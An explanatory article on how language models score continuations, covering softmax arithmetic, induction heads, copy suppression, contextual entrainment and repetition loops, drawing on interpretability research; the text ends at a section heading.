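# How language models weigh surface repetition against inference when they continue a text

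## How a model scores a continuation, and what can sway the score

A language model is a computer system that gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict enormous amounts of text piece by piece. To write, the model scores every possible next word based on the text so far, adds one of them, and repeats the process.

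Several things can raise a word's score. The word may already have appeared in the text, or it may be related in meaning to other words nearby. It may also follow from what the text describes, or be the usual word in that position in the model's training data. Researchers try to tell these influences apart because a continuation that seems to show understanding may have a simpler cause.

The text "Tom dropped the glass on the stone floor. The glass was ..." could plausibly continue with "broken", "dropped" or "full". All three are grammatical, so grammar alone does not determine which one comes next. "Broken" follows from the event, "dropped" repeats a word from the first sentence, and "full" is a word people often write about glasses, whatever has happened to this one.

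### From text to tokens

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), most English tokens correspond roughly to words, often with the preceding space attached. Words in other languages break into more tokens. The book's German example, the title of a paper by Einstein, has 12 words and 27 tokens.

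The list of tokens usually comes from a counting procedure. *Tokenization*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes a common one called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the list reaches the size its designers want. Common words tend to become single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several.

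If a candidate word consists of two tokens, its probability is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Comparisons are simplest when every candidate is a single token, and the arithmetic below assumes that "dropped", "broken" and "full" are single tokens.

### From logits to probabilities

For every token in its vocabulary the model produces a logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the total:

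P(word) = exp(logit of the word) / sum of exp(logit) over all candidates

The logits in this table are invented. The columns on the right show the effect of adding 2 to the repeated word's logit while keeping the other two unchanged.

| Candidate | Logit | exp(logit) | Share | Logit with 2 added to "dropped" | exp(logit) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dropped" | 4 | 54.6 | 24% | 6 | 403.4 | 71% |
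| "broken" | 5 | 148.4 | 67% | 5 | 148.4 | 26% |
| "full" | 3 | 20.1 | 9% | 3 | 20.1 | 4% |

The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding. The percentages are shares among only three words. A real model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so words such as "still" or "in" would get some of it.

The probability of "broken" falls from 67% to 26% even though its logit stays the same. Probabilities must sum to one, so when one word becomes more probable, the others must lose probability overall, and a fall in a word's probability doesn't prove that anything counted against that word. Differences between logits are safer to interpret. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, which *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives as the reason for working with logit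 differences. The logit for "broken" is 2 higher than the logit for "full" in both halves of the table, so "broken" is about 7.4 times (e squared) as probable as "full" in both, however many other words the vocabulary contains. A single logit has no meaning by itself, since adding 10 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

Many experiments instead report surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word. A higher surprisal means a less expected word. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In the table, "broken" rises from 0.59 bits to 1.95, and "dropped" falls from 2.03 to 0.50. As Jurafsky and Martin show, training adjusts the network to lower the average surprisal of the token that actually came next.

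### Choosing a word

A decoding rule then uses the probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it gives "broken" with the first set of logits and "dropped" with the second. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. With the first set, sampling among the three words would still give "dropped" about one time in four.

A setting called temperature lies between these methods. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the first set of logits becomes 8, 10 and 6, and the share of "broken" rises from 67% to 87%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, but it changes how often the weaker ones appear, so one sampled word is weak evidence about the scores behind it. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but its output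 doesn't show how close the second-highest score was.

### Where a logit comes from

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two types of component that make these additions.

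An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current position. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, uses those weights to mix the information at those positions, transforms the mix and adds the result to the stream. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, adding numbers to the stream based on the patterns already there. Only attention moves information between positions, so at the end of the glass text, after "was", the words "dropped" and "stone" can affect the next word only through attention heads.

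To get a word's logit, the model multiplies the final list of numbers, entry by entry, by a list that belongs to that word and adds up the products. Since the final list is a sum, the logit splits into one part from each head, one from each feed-forward block, and one from the token the position started with. Ferrando and colleagues call a component's part its direct logit attribution. Subtracting a head's part for "dropped" from its part for "broken" gives how much that head directly favours "broken" over "dropped".

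Treating influences as adding up in the scores in this way is a useful simplification. The network rescales the stream just before the last step, so the map to logits is, in the wording of *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), only approximately linear. Later components also read what earlier ones wrote, and may remove it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates that this can make direct attributions misleading, because a head may get credit for a contribution that a later layer has cancelled. Repetition may also work through many heads, and one head may serve several influences, so "repetition adds 2" is shorthand for the net effect of many components.

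To ablate a component, an experimenter sets its output to zero, runs the text again and compares the scores. If one head supplied all of the extra 2 for "dropped" in the table, ablating it would bring that logit back to 4, and "broken" would lead again. The comparison also includes the head's effect through later components, which direct attribution leaves out.

Ferrando and colleagues caution that an output of zero may be unlike anything the component produces on ordinary text, and that this alone may make later layers behave oddly. Some experimenters therefore substitute the component's average output over many texts, or its output on a different text. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that other components may make up for the missing one, so that a head that normally matters a good deal appears to matter little. All such work requires access to the inside of the network. Outsiders have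 that access only for open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained numbers.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on requests paired with suitable responses, usually with other stages after that. Both produce one token at a time, as described above, but the later training changes which continuations score highly.

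Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model continued with "The small dog crossed the road." This output begins by repeating three words of the prompt and is a reasonable continuation of the text, but it fails to answer the request.

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models affects any test built on unfinished sentences. A base model receives "The glass was" as text to continue. An instruction-tuned model normally receives it inside a conversation, with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) in front and markers that separate the speakers. It may reply with a whole sentence or a remark about the glass, in which case the first token of its reply is not the missing word. Two models can therefore differ on such a test because of the conversation format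 as well as their training.

### The influences

The influences that can raise a candidate's score have these definitions:

- Sequence copying continues a string as it continued when it appeared earlier in the text; the attention heads that specialise in this are induction heads.
- Contextual entrainment is the rise in a token's score because the token has appeared in the text, whether or not it is relevant.
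- Association is the rise in a word's score because it is related in meaning to earlier words, without the text giving a reason for it.
- Event inference favours a continuation because it follows from what the text says happened.
- The world-knowledge prior is the preference a model brings from training, measured without the context under study.

Surface repetition covers both sequence copying and contextual entrainment. The two are easy to confuse, and the glass text shows why we should distinguish them. The last token before the gap is "was", which has not occurred earlier in the text, so plain sequence copying has no earlier continuation to copy. One token earlier, after "The glass", copying would favour "on", because "on" followed "the glass" in the first sentence. If repetition raises the score of "dropped" in the gap, it does so through contextual entrainment. The scores of "Tom" and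 "floor" may rise too, but they start so low in that position that the rise is barely noticeable. When the context raises a wrong candidate's score in this way, researchers call it a distractor.

Event inference also has to be distinguished carefully from the world-knowledge prior, because both depend on training. The model has to learn in training that glass breaks on stone, since that fact isn't in the text. The prior doesn't depend on the event described, so an experimenter can measure it by giving the model "The glass was" without the first sentence and reading the scores. Any preference for "full" in those scores can't come from the sentence about Tom. Event inference is the part of the score for "broken" that depends on what Tom did, rather than on which words the sentence about him contains.

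### Why a test needs candidates that pull apart

The last distinction, between association and event inference, is the hard one to measure. "Broken" follows from the fall, but it is also closely associated with "glass" because people often write "broken glass". Suppose two models both give "broken" a logit of 5. In the first, the prior contributes 1, association 1 and event inference 3. In the second, the prior contributes 1, association 4 and event inference 0. If the other two words score 4 and 3 in both models, the models produce identical probabilities and the same word. A reader who sees "broken" and concludes that the model followed the story would be right only about the first model.

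The models behave differently only when the text changes so that the influences favour different words. Suppose a version keeps the vocabulary but has Tom *nearly* drop the glass, and for simplicity nothing else shifts. In the model that relied on event inference, the logit for "broken" falls from 5 to 2 and its share falls from 67% to 9%, so "dropped" now leads. The model that relied on association still writes "broken".

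A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. Suppose "dropped" beats "broken" by 1. Repetition may have been unusually strong, giving logits of 6 and 5, or event inference unusually weak, giving logits of 4 and 3. A third candidate can help distinguish these cases if neither change affects its logit. If "full" stays at 3, "dropped" leads it by 3 when repetition is strong and by 1 when inference is weak.

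Looking only at the output word also misses influences too weak to change it. In the original example, adding 0.9 to the score for "dropped" raises its probability from 24% to 44%, but greedy decoding still gives "broken", at 49%. Adding 1.1 changes the output to "dropped". A count of output words would record no effect for the first addition and a complete reversal for the second, though the two are nearly the same size. This is why careful experiments compare logits, probabilities or surprisals for a fixed set of candidates, all grammatical in the gap, and change one feature of the text at a time.

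## Copying a sequence that has occurred before

Sequence copying raises the score of token B when B came after token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again. Researchers write the pattern as A B ... A, then B. This rule works the same way for any pair of tokens, so it requires no knowledge of grammar or word meaning.

The standard description of this behaviour is in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which a model that copies would continue with "sat on the mat". Once a copy starts, it tends to keep going, because after each copied token the model looks for what followed that token earlier and copies that next. "Cat" leads to "sat", and "sat" leads to "on".

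### How an induction head works

The attention heads that copy in this way, called induction heads, depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. In the string of random tokens "lamp seven of grey kick lamp seven", where the last two tokens repeat the first two, it records "lamp" at each "seven".

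| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | seven | comes after "lamp" |
| 3 | of | comes after "seven" |
| 4 | grey | comes after "of" |
| 5 | kick | comes after "grey" |
| 6 | lamp | comes after "kick" |
| 7 | seven | comes after "lamp" |

The induction head then acts at position 7. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position up to and including it. Here the query comes from the current token, "seven", and the keys come from the records in the last column. Only position 3 matches, so it gets most of the weight. The head copies the identity of the token at position 3, "of", to position 7, and its output raises the logit of that token. If the model writes "of", the same steps at position 8 lead to "grey".

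Without the previous-token head, position 3 would hold information about "of" but not about "seven", so the query would have nothing to match. A model with one layer of attention can't first record the previous token and then use that record. Accordingly, Olsson and colleagues report induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how these networks work internally, further layers and feed-forward blocks make the mechanism more complex in larger models.

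Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence that appears twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens rule out most other explanations for a correct prediction, because the string describes no events and training gives a model no reason to predict "of" after "seven". Contextual entrainment could still help a little by raising the logits of all the tokens that have already appeared. But a model that used only the set of five tokens would give each one equal probability, for a surprisal of 2.3 bits per token. To bring the surprisal close to zero, the model has to use their order.

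### Evidence from ablation and training

The evidence that induction heads cause copying is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its surprisal at the 500th token of a text with its surprisal at the 50th. When they ablated induction heads in small models, much of this gain disappeared. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. Induction heads form early in training, at the same time as the models suddenly get better at using context.

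In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the trained numbers in a network), on predicting long sequences built from repeated blocks of random tokens. When they set all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest got much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference, so the damage was probably not just the effect of removing many heads.

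Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to use examples and other information in the prompt without further training. They suggested that the heads can also complete approximate patterns, in which the current token only resembles the earlier A. The broader claim about in-context learning is still disputed, and other researchers have since argued that heads which represent the task as a whole matter more for learning from examples. Even if the broader claim is wrong, induction heads could still play a part in literal copying.

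When copying appears in training also depends on what researchers measure. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer model on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they gave it 50 random sequences joined end to end, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and checked whether it supplied that sequence's last six. The training loss (the average surprisal on the training text) had levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but accuracy on the copying test stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion.

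That jump seems much later than the one Olsson and colleagues found, but the tests differ. In the model that Lv and colleagues trained, the gain in surprisal from a longer context had stabilised by about 1.85 billion tokens. Picking out one of 50 sequences and reproducing six tokens without error is much harder than getting some benefit from context. A model may therefore have induction heads and still copy unreliably from a long text that contains many sequences.

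### Choosing among several earlier continuations

In ordinary text, a token that has appeared before has usually been followed by more than one different token. The word "the" may have come before twenty different nouns, and an attention head that treated all twenty alike would be of little use.

Saanum and colleagues built sequences in which a token's correct successor depended on the surrounding block, so the same token could be followed by different tokens in different blocks. Induction heads in earlier layers spread their attention over the successors regardless of the block, while some in later layers came to favour the successor from the matching block. This preference depended partly on a head that attends to the previous token. When the researchers ablated that head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors but almost completely stopped favouring those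 from the matching block.

The researchers found a similar contrast in English. Their text mentioned San Antonio, where the speaker saw the Alamo, and San Francisco, with its bridge. It stopped just after the word "San" in a sentence about how much the Alamo had made the speaker like the city. One late induction head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally.

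The result shows that copying can be the last step of a process that uses much more than the preceding token. It doesn't establish that the late head inferred which city the speaker meant, because "Alamo" stood close to "Antonio" in the text, and the random sequences show that these heads can use surrounding tokens that have no meaning. Knowledge from training could also link the Alamo to San Antonio.

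Another experiment suggests that word order affects the choice even when there is a good reason to repeat a word. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines sentences in which naming a country twice isn't redundant. The induction heads of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, attended most strongly to the repeated country when the second pair of countries came in the same order as before.

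Longer matches usually attract more attention too. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of the open-weight model Mistral-7B on passages from novels. He found 107 heads that clearly preferred places where one token matched, and in 101 of these the preference grew substantially as the match got longer. But match length didn't fully explain which occurrence a head selected. The heads that were best at reading distant text selected the earlier occurrence with the longest match before it only about half the time.

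### A route for strings and a route for words

The account so far treats copying as a token-by-token process. People can copy nonsense letter by letter, but they can also read a familiar phrase and write it out from their understanding of the words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have a similar second way of copying.

The researchers took words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed such a word after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string. At the end of the repeated string, a head that copies single tokens should promote "w", while a head that copies the whole word should already carry information about the token after it, "ax".

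To find such heads, the researchers inserted each head's output at that point into a run on a different text, where the word hadn't appeared earlier. They then measured whether this made "ax" more likely after "w". For heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the very next token. The two rankings of heads had little overlap. With random tokens, the largest increases in the probability of later tokens were at most a third as large as with real words and names.

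The heads in the two rankings also attend to different places. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token. Concept heads, which is Feucht and colleagues' term for heads that copy whole words, attend to its last token, where the network has been able to combine the word's tokens.

The researchers then used ablation to show what each group of heads contributes, replacing the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages over ordinary text. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which held translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of those words. This table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

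| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. The effects of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on much less text. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning-based tasks for these words.

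When asked to copy a literary sentence with 32 of its token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B reproduced most of the content but changed the wording. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and turned "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, began to write it in a more compact form. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because ablating that many produced paraphrase without stopping the copying altogether. Still, the examples fit the results on the word lists.

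Feucht and colleagues also tested whether concept heads carry something more general than an English spelling. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into the model while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the word from the Spanish prompt in Chinese, with the heads supplying the word and the rest of the network supplying the language.

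English copying survived both ablations, so we can't tell from a perfect copy which route produced it. A change of wording also doesn't show that the model has inferred anything beyond the text. If a text states that a glass broke and the model later writes "shattered", it may have carried the earlier word forward by the concept route. Event inference requires more, because the text about Tom states only that he dropped the glass, and there is no earlier word meaning "broken" to copy.

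Whether a model finds an earlier passage by its wording or its meaning may also depend on distance. Oskin planted passages in long documents and asked models questions about them. When a question described the passage without sharing a word with it, the models succeeded 95% of the time if the passage was at the front of the window, but only 0% to 16% of the time at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At those distances, even a model with 70 billion parameters depended on shared words to find the passage.

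### Heads that lower the score of a copy

Some attention heads work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these in GPT-2 Small (*Copy Suppression*, 2023). Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers promote "love" because it has already appeared. Head 7 in layer 10 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit. This raises the probability of the expected word, "war", without changing the logit of "war".

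An induction head uses the current token to decide where to attend, while the suppressing head uses the token the network is about to predict. If that token occurs earlier in the text, the head attends to it there and lowers its score. McDougall and colleagues checked both the attention and the suppression in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. In an idealised version of the attention calculation, 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when predicted, match their own earlier occurrence better than any other token.

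The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with the originals. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. This is an unusually full account of a single component, but it covers only one head in a small, old model. The researchers could not say why training produces such heads, but they showed that this one lowers the model's average surprisal, so it must correct bad copies more often than it spoils good ones.

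Copy suppression is also a reason for caution about ablation. In one standard test sentence, John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives a bottle of milk to somebody. Three heads in GPT-2 Small copy "John" to the output, and two suppressing heads make it less likely again. Ablating the three copying heads leaves the suppressing heads with less to act on, so their negative effect shrinks. McDougall and colleagues found that this explained 39% of the compensation elsewhere in the network, so part of the apparent repair is just weaker suppression. Experiments in which the prompt contradicts facts from training also find heads that oppose copying.

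### How people read repeated text

People remember a passage they have just read, but seldom word for word. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared 100 people with GPT-2 Small on five passages from spoken stories, each appearing two to four times in a row.

The participants saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and the participants typed a guess at the next one. They knew the text would repeat, but not where. The researchers first adjusted the model so that its tokens were whole words, then scored how often its top choice was right.

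For one passage that appeared three times, the word-by-word correlation between human and model accuracy fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly with each presentation, while the model was almost perfect after seeing the passage once. This gap in accuracy is a firmer finding than the fall in correlation. Part of that fall occurred because the model got nearly every word right, which left little variation in its accuracy to correlate with human accuracy.

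The cause appeared to be some of the attention heads from the sixth of the model's 12 layers onwards, which attended to the token that had followed the current word in the previous presentation. By the third presentation, these heads attended to the corresponding tokens in both earlier ones.

Vaidya and colleagues then tried to make the model forget more as people do. Before the softmax that turns a head's scores into attention weights, they added a bonus that shrinks with distance:

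bonus at distance k = α × k^(−exp(β))

Each head in the chosen layer has its own α and β. In an example from the paper, α is 0.373 and β is close to zero, so the bonus is 0.373 for the previous word and about 0.006 for a word 64 places back. All else being equal, the previous word gets about 1.4 times as much weight as the distant one. The bonus shrinks with distance following a power law, which resembles the way human memory fades. The researchers fitted α and β to human accuracy on one passage and tested the result on the other four.

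Applying the change to layer 6 raised the correlation with people on repeated presentations by 0.2 and lowered it on first presentations by about 0.03. But it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary stories, raising perplexity (2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits) by more than 40%. Layer 9 gave a better tradeoff, with the largest gain in correlation on repeated text and a rise in perplexity of roughly 15%. The change helped at least slightly in every layer, including those before the induction pattern appears, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the model and people to induction heads alone.

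Psychologists use surprisal from language models to predict how long people spend on each word. For some years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but from around 2022, more capable models matched them worse. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute this change to models having too much memory, both of their training data and of the text being read.

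A transformer can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier without any fading. Models can give repeated passages probabilities close to one, while people rereading a passage speed up less than they would if they remembered it verbatim. Several studies have also found that models match reading times better when they have less access to earlier words, though not all the results agree. The argument that memory of the text causes the mismatch with human reading is persuasive for repeated text, where there are direct comparisons. It's less certain how much of the general decline in fit to reading times comes from this memory, since newer models also encode far more facts and phrases than most readers know.

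A model's low surprisal on a repeated word is therefore weak evidence that a person would expect it. Anyone comparing models with people on a story has to check how much of the critical wording has already appeared.

### Why repetition turns into a loop

When a model copies its own output, it may write the same sentence again and again. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a repeating cycle in 82% of cases. Pythia-1.4B is small and isn't trained to follow requests, so this figure doesn't apply to current chatbots, but the model makes the process easy to study.

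Each repeat makes the next one more likely. Mahaut and Franzon observed this and credit the earlier finding to Xu and colleagues, whose 2022 paper *Learning to Break the Loop* called it self-reinforcement. Induction heads are a plausible explanation. After one repeat, the current token has two earlier occurrences followed by the same token, and after another it has three. Suppose each matching place contributes 4 to the total from which a head computes its attention weights, and all other positions together contribute 6. One match gets 40% of the attention, two together get 57%, and three get 67%. The matching text before the current token also grows longer with each cycle, which should increase attention to matching places in nearly all of the 107 heads that Oskin found to favour them.

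The training text may also contribute to copying. Ordinary prose seldom repeats a sentence five times, but the web contains much repetitive material, such as lists and templates. If a line has already appeared five times, a sixth may well be the best prediction.

Greedy decoding makes loops worse because it removes any chance of escaping them. Cycles in Mahaut and Franzon's larger models averaged about 25 tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, sampling from the full distribution completes another cycle only 7% of the time. At 0.99 per token it does so 78% of the time, and at 0.999 nearly 98%. Greedy decoding completes the cycle every time. Sampling can therefore break a loop before the repeats have pushed the probabilities up, but it has little effect on an established loop.

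*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) shows that the most probable text is often not good text. In *Interpretation Errors* (2023), the dissertation that includes this work, Holtzman describes such degeneration as a failure that arises when people treat probability as correctness. The 2020 paper popularized top-p sampling as a remedy. This method samples from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a limit p. In the glass example, where "broken" had 67% and "dropped" 24%, a limit of 0.9 would keep both words, while 0.5 would keep only "broken".

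When a loop is so strong that the next token of the cycle has a probability above p, that token is the only one left in the set, and top-p sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding. Consistent with this, Mahaut and Franzon found that nearly all outputs still contained repetition with p below 0.5, and that top-p became less effective as they put more copies of the cycle in the prompt. Other remedies lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This can stop a loop, but it also penalizes names and technical terms that a text needs to repeat.

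### Whether all loops have the same cause

Mahaut and Franzon tested this by getting the model to output the same loop in two ways. In the natural condition, the model began with ordinary text and drifted into the loop. In the other, the researchers took the loop out of its original text and gave it to the model twice, as an example to copy.

In natural loops the model gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the start, whereas in copied loops the probabilities began low and rose sharply around the second cycle. To see which heads contributed, the researchers translated each head's output into scores for the token that would continue the cycle and for the most likely token that would end it. Two heads supported the cycle in both kinds of loop, a third contributed strongly only in natural loops, and a fourth only in copied ones. Many heads gave some support to natural loops, but in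 copied loops a few counteracted the cycle, more strongly as it continued.

Copied and natural loops also behaved differently under top-p sampling. When the prompt contained several copies of the cycle, copied loops usually kept the same wording, while natural loops kept repeating but often changed what they repeated. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that natural loops begin with a broad contribution from the context, and that ordinary copying also contributes after two cycles, when there is enough repeated text to copy.

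This is good evidence that loops don't all start the same way, but weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms. The researchers chose the natural prompts because they had led to loops, so high confidence at the beginning partly results from that selection. They measured what the heads contributed without ablating them. The two conditions also looked much more alike in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

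*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make models waste computation, describes two accounts of repetitive loops. One is a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads come to dominate the logits, outweighing other heads. The corresponding remedy is to scale down the induction heads' output. The other account treats natural loops as a fallback that appears very early in training, with attention collapsing onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. Both accounts may be right, since an overactive copying mechanism could explain why a loop is hard to leave, and a fallback could explain why it begins.

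Any change to the network meant to stop loops involves a trade-off, because the heads that sustain loops also help a model follow patterns in a prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) ablates induction heads together with individual feed-forward units that drive repetition, to test whether changing those units can reduce unwanted repetition while leaving useful copying intact.

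### Giving copying a component of its own

Some recent designs handle part of the copying process outside the ordinary attention heads. Oskin's system stores distant text outside the model's usual context window and uses an index of rare words to retrieve relevant passages. The model's own heads still copy the text.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a separate component for copying at the end of the network because repetition is so common. In a large collection of educational web pages, about 60% of the tokens had already appeared within the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. To copy a token, an ordinary transformer has to score its whole vocabulary, and this final step passes back very little of the training signal. The new component avoids this step by choosing a position in the earlier text instead of a word in the vocabulary.

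The model then mixes two probabilities for each token:

P(token) = (1 − λ) × P from the vocabulary + λ × P from copying

The network computes a new λ, the weight given to copying, at every step. If λ is 0.4, and a token has a probability of 0.05 from the vocabulary and 0.9 from copying, its combined probability is 0.39. When the token appears at several earlier positions, the copying component adds up their probabilities. If no earlier position fits, the copying component can lower λ, which shifts weight back to the vocabulary.

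Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the copying component, and tested them on random sequences that appeared twice. When the whole text was 128 tokens long, the models with the component used 4 induction heads, while the ordinary ones used between 13 and 15. The difference in copying was largest at longer distances. At 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with full attention predicted the repeated half worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would, even though the whole text fitted in its training context. The matching model with the copying component was almost perfect.

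Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped the new component's training signal from reaching the rest of the network. The component therefore changes what the other layers learn, as well as copying tokens at the end. The models also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy.

λ is useful for studying completions because it measures part of the copying in each prediction, but it doesn't cleanly separate surface repetition from everything else. Some induction heads remain in the network, and they can still raise a repeated word through the vocabulary scores. The copying component also selects the position to copy from using everything the earlier layers have computed, which may include an inference about which earlier word fits. Godey and Artzi haven't yet tested the design above 1.7 billion parameters.

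## Raising a word because it has appeared

Unlike sequence copying, contextual entrainment needs no matching token to set it off. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave the effect its name and measure it with a subtraction:

change for token t = logit of t with the context − logit of t without the context

In the glass text, an experimenter would measure the logit of "dropped" after both sentences and again after "The glass was" alone. If these logits were 6 and 4, the change would be 2.

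The subtraction measures the context's entire effect on a token, so a positive result isn't always due to entrainment. "Broken" would probably show a positive change too, although the first sentence doesn't contain it. To isolate entrainment, a test needs a context that gives the model no other reason to prefer the word. Since only differences between logits affect the probabilities, the test also has to compare the change for one token with the change for another, usually the right answer.

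### Four types of context

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from LRE, a collection of simple facts grouped into relations such as country and capital. Each prompt had a context followed by a query, either an unfinished sentence or a question with the start of its answer. One query was "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with "orange" as the right answer.

| Type of context | Example | Distractor |
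|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The counterfactual statement is about bananas and the query is about mangoes, so the statement doesn't support the answer "green", even if it is taken as true.

The researchers tested GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The distractor's score rose in every model. Distractors typically began with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context multiplied it by 10 to 100. These are the average logits for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

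| Context | Distractor, without context | Distractor, with context | Change for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 | 13.02 | +0.75 |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 | 7.96 | −1.23 |
| Random | 3.19 | 7.19 | −1.17 |

The random row is the best evidence for entrainment. "Promotion" doesn't make sense as the colour of a mango, and no matching token leads up to it. The right answer's logit fell while the random word's rose, so the gain wasn't part of a general rise in the logits.

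Related contexts are harder to interpret because they can raise the distractor in other ways. In the prompts about company headquarters, the context and the query both have "in the city of" just before the answer, so an induction head could copy the earlier city. A related sentence also indicates what kind of answer the query calls for. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia and the Russian language came first, the model's top choices became "Spanish" and similar words. This effect explains why related contexts raised the right answer as well as the distractor.

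The size of the rise also depended on the distractor's starting score. Colour words already scored highly in the fruit queries, and related sentences raised them by only 1.2 for the inside of the fruit and 0.6 for the outside. Irrelevant sentences raised their words by 4.7 and 5.1, respectively. Copy suppression may explain some of the difference, since the suppressing head in GPT-2 Small acts on repeated words that the model is already about to predict. Nobody has tested that explanation on these prompts.

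False statements about another subject raised their distractors more than true ones did. In a query about Greece, for example, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment doesn't need meaning but that meaning affects its strength. Their results rule out the idea that every token gains a fixed amount by appearing, but don't explain why false statements have a larger effect.

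Repeating a word more times doesn't always make it more probable. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) tested 13 open models with different numbers of copies. As Wang added copies, the word's probability rose and then levelled off if the gap was right next to them, but peaked early and then declined if the gap was further away. Synonyms and longer texts didn't produce the same decline, so it seems to depend on exact repetition. Repeating a distractor in an experiment to strengthen its effect may therefore weaken the effect.

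### Entrainment heads

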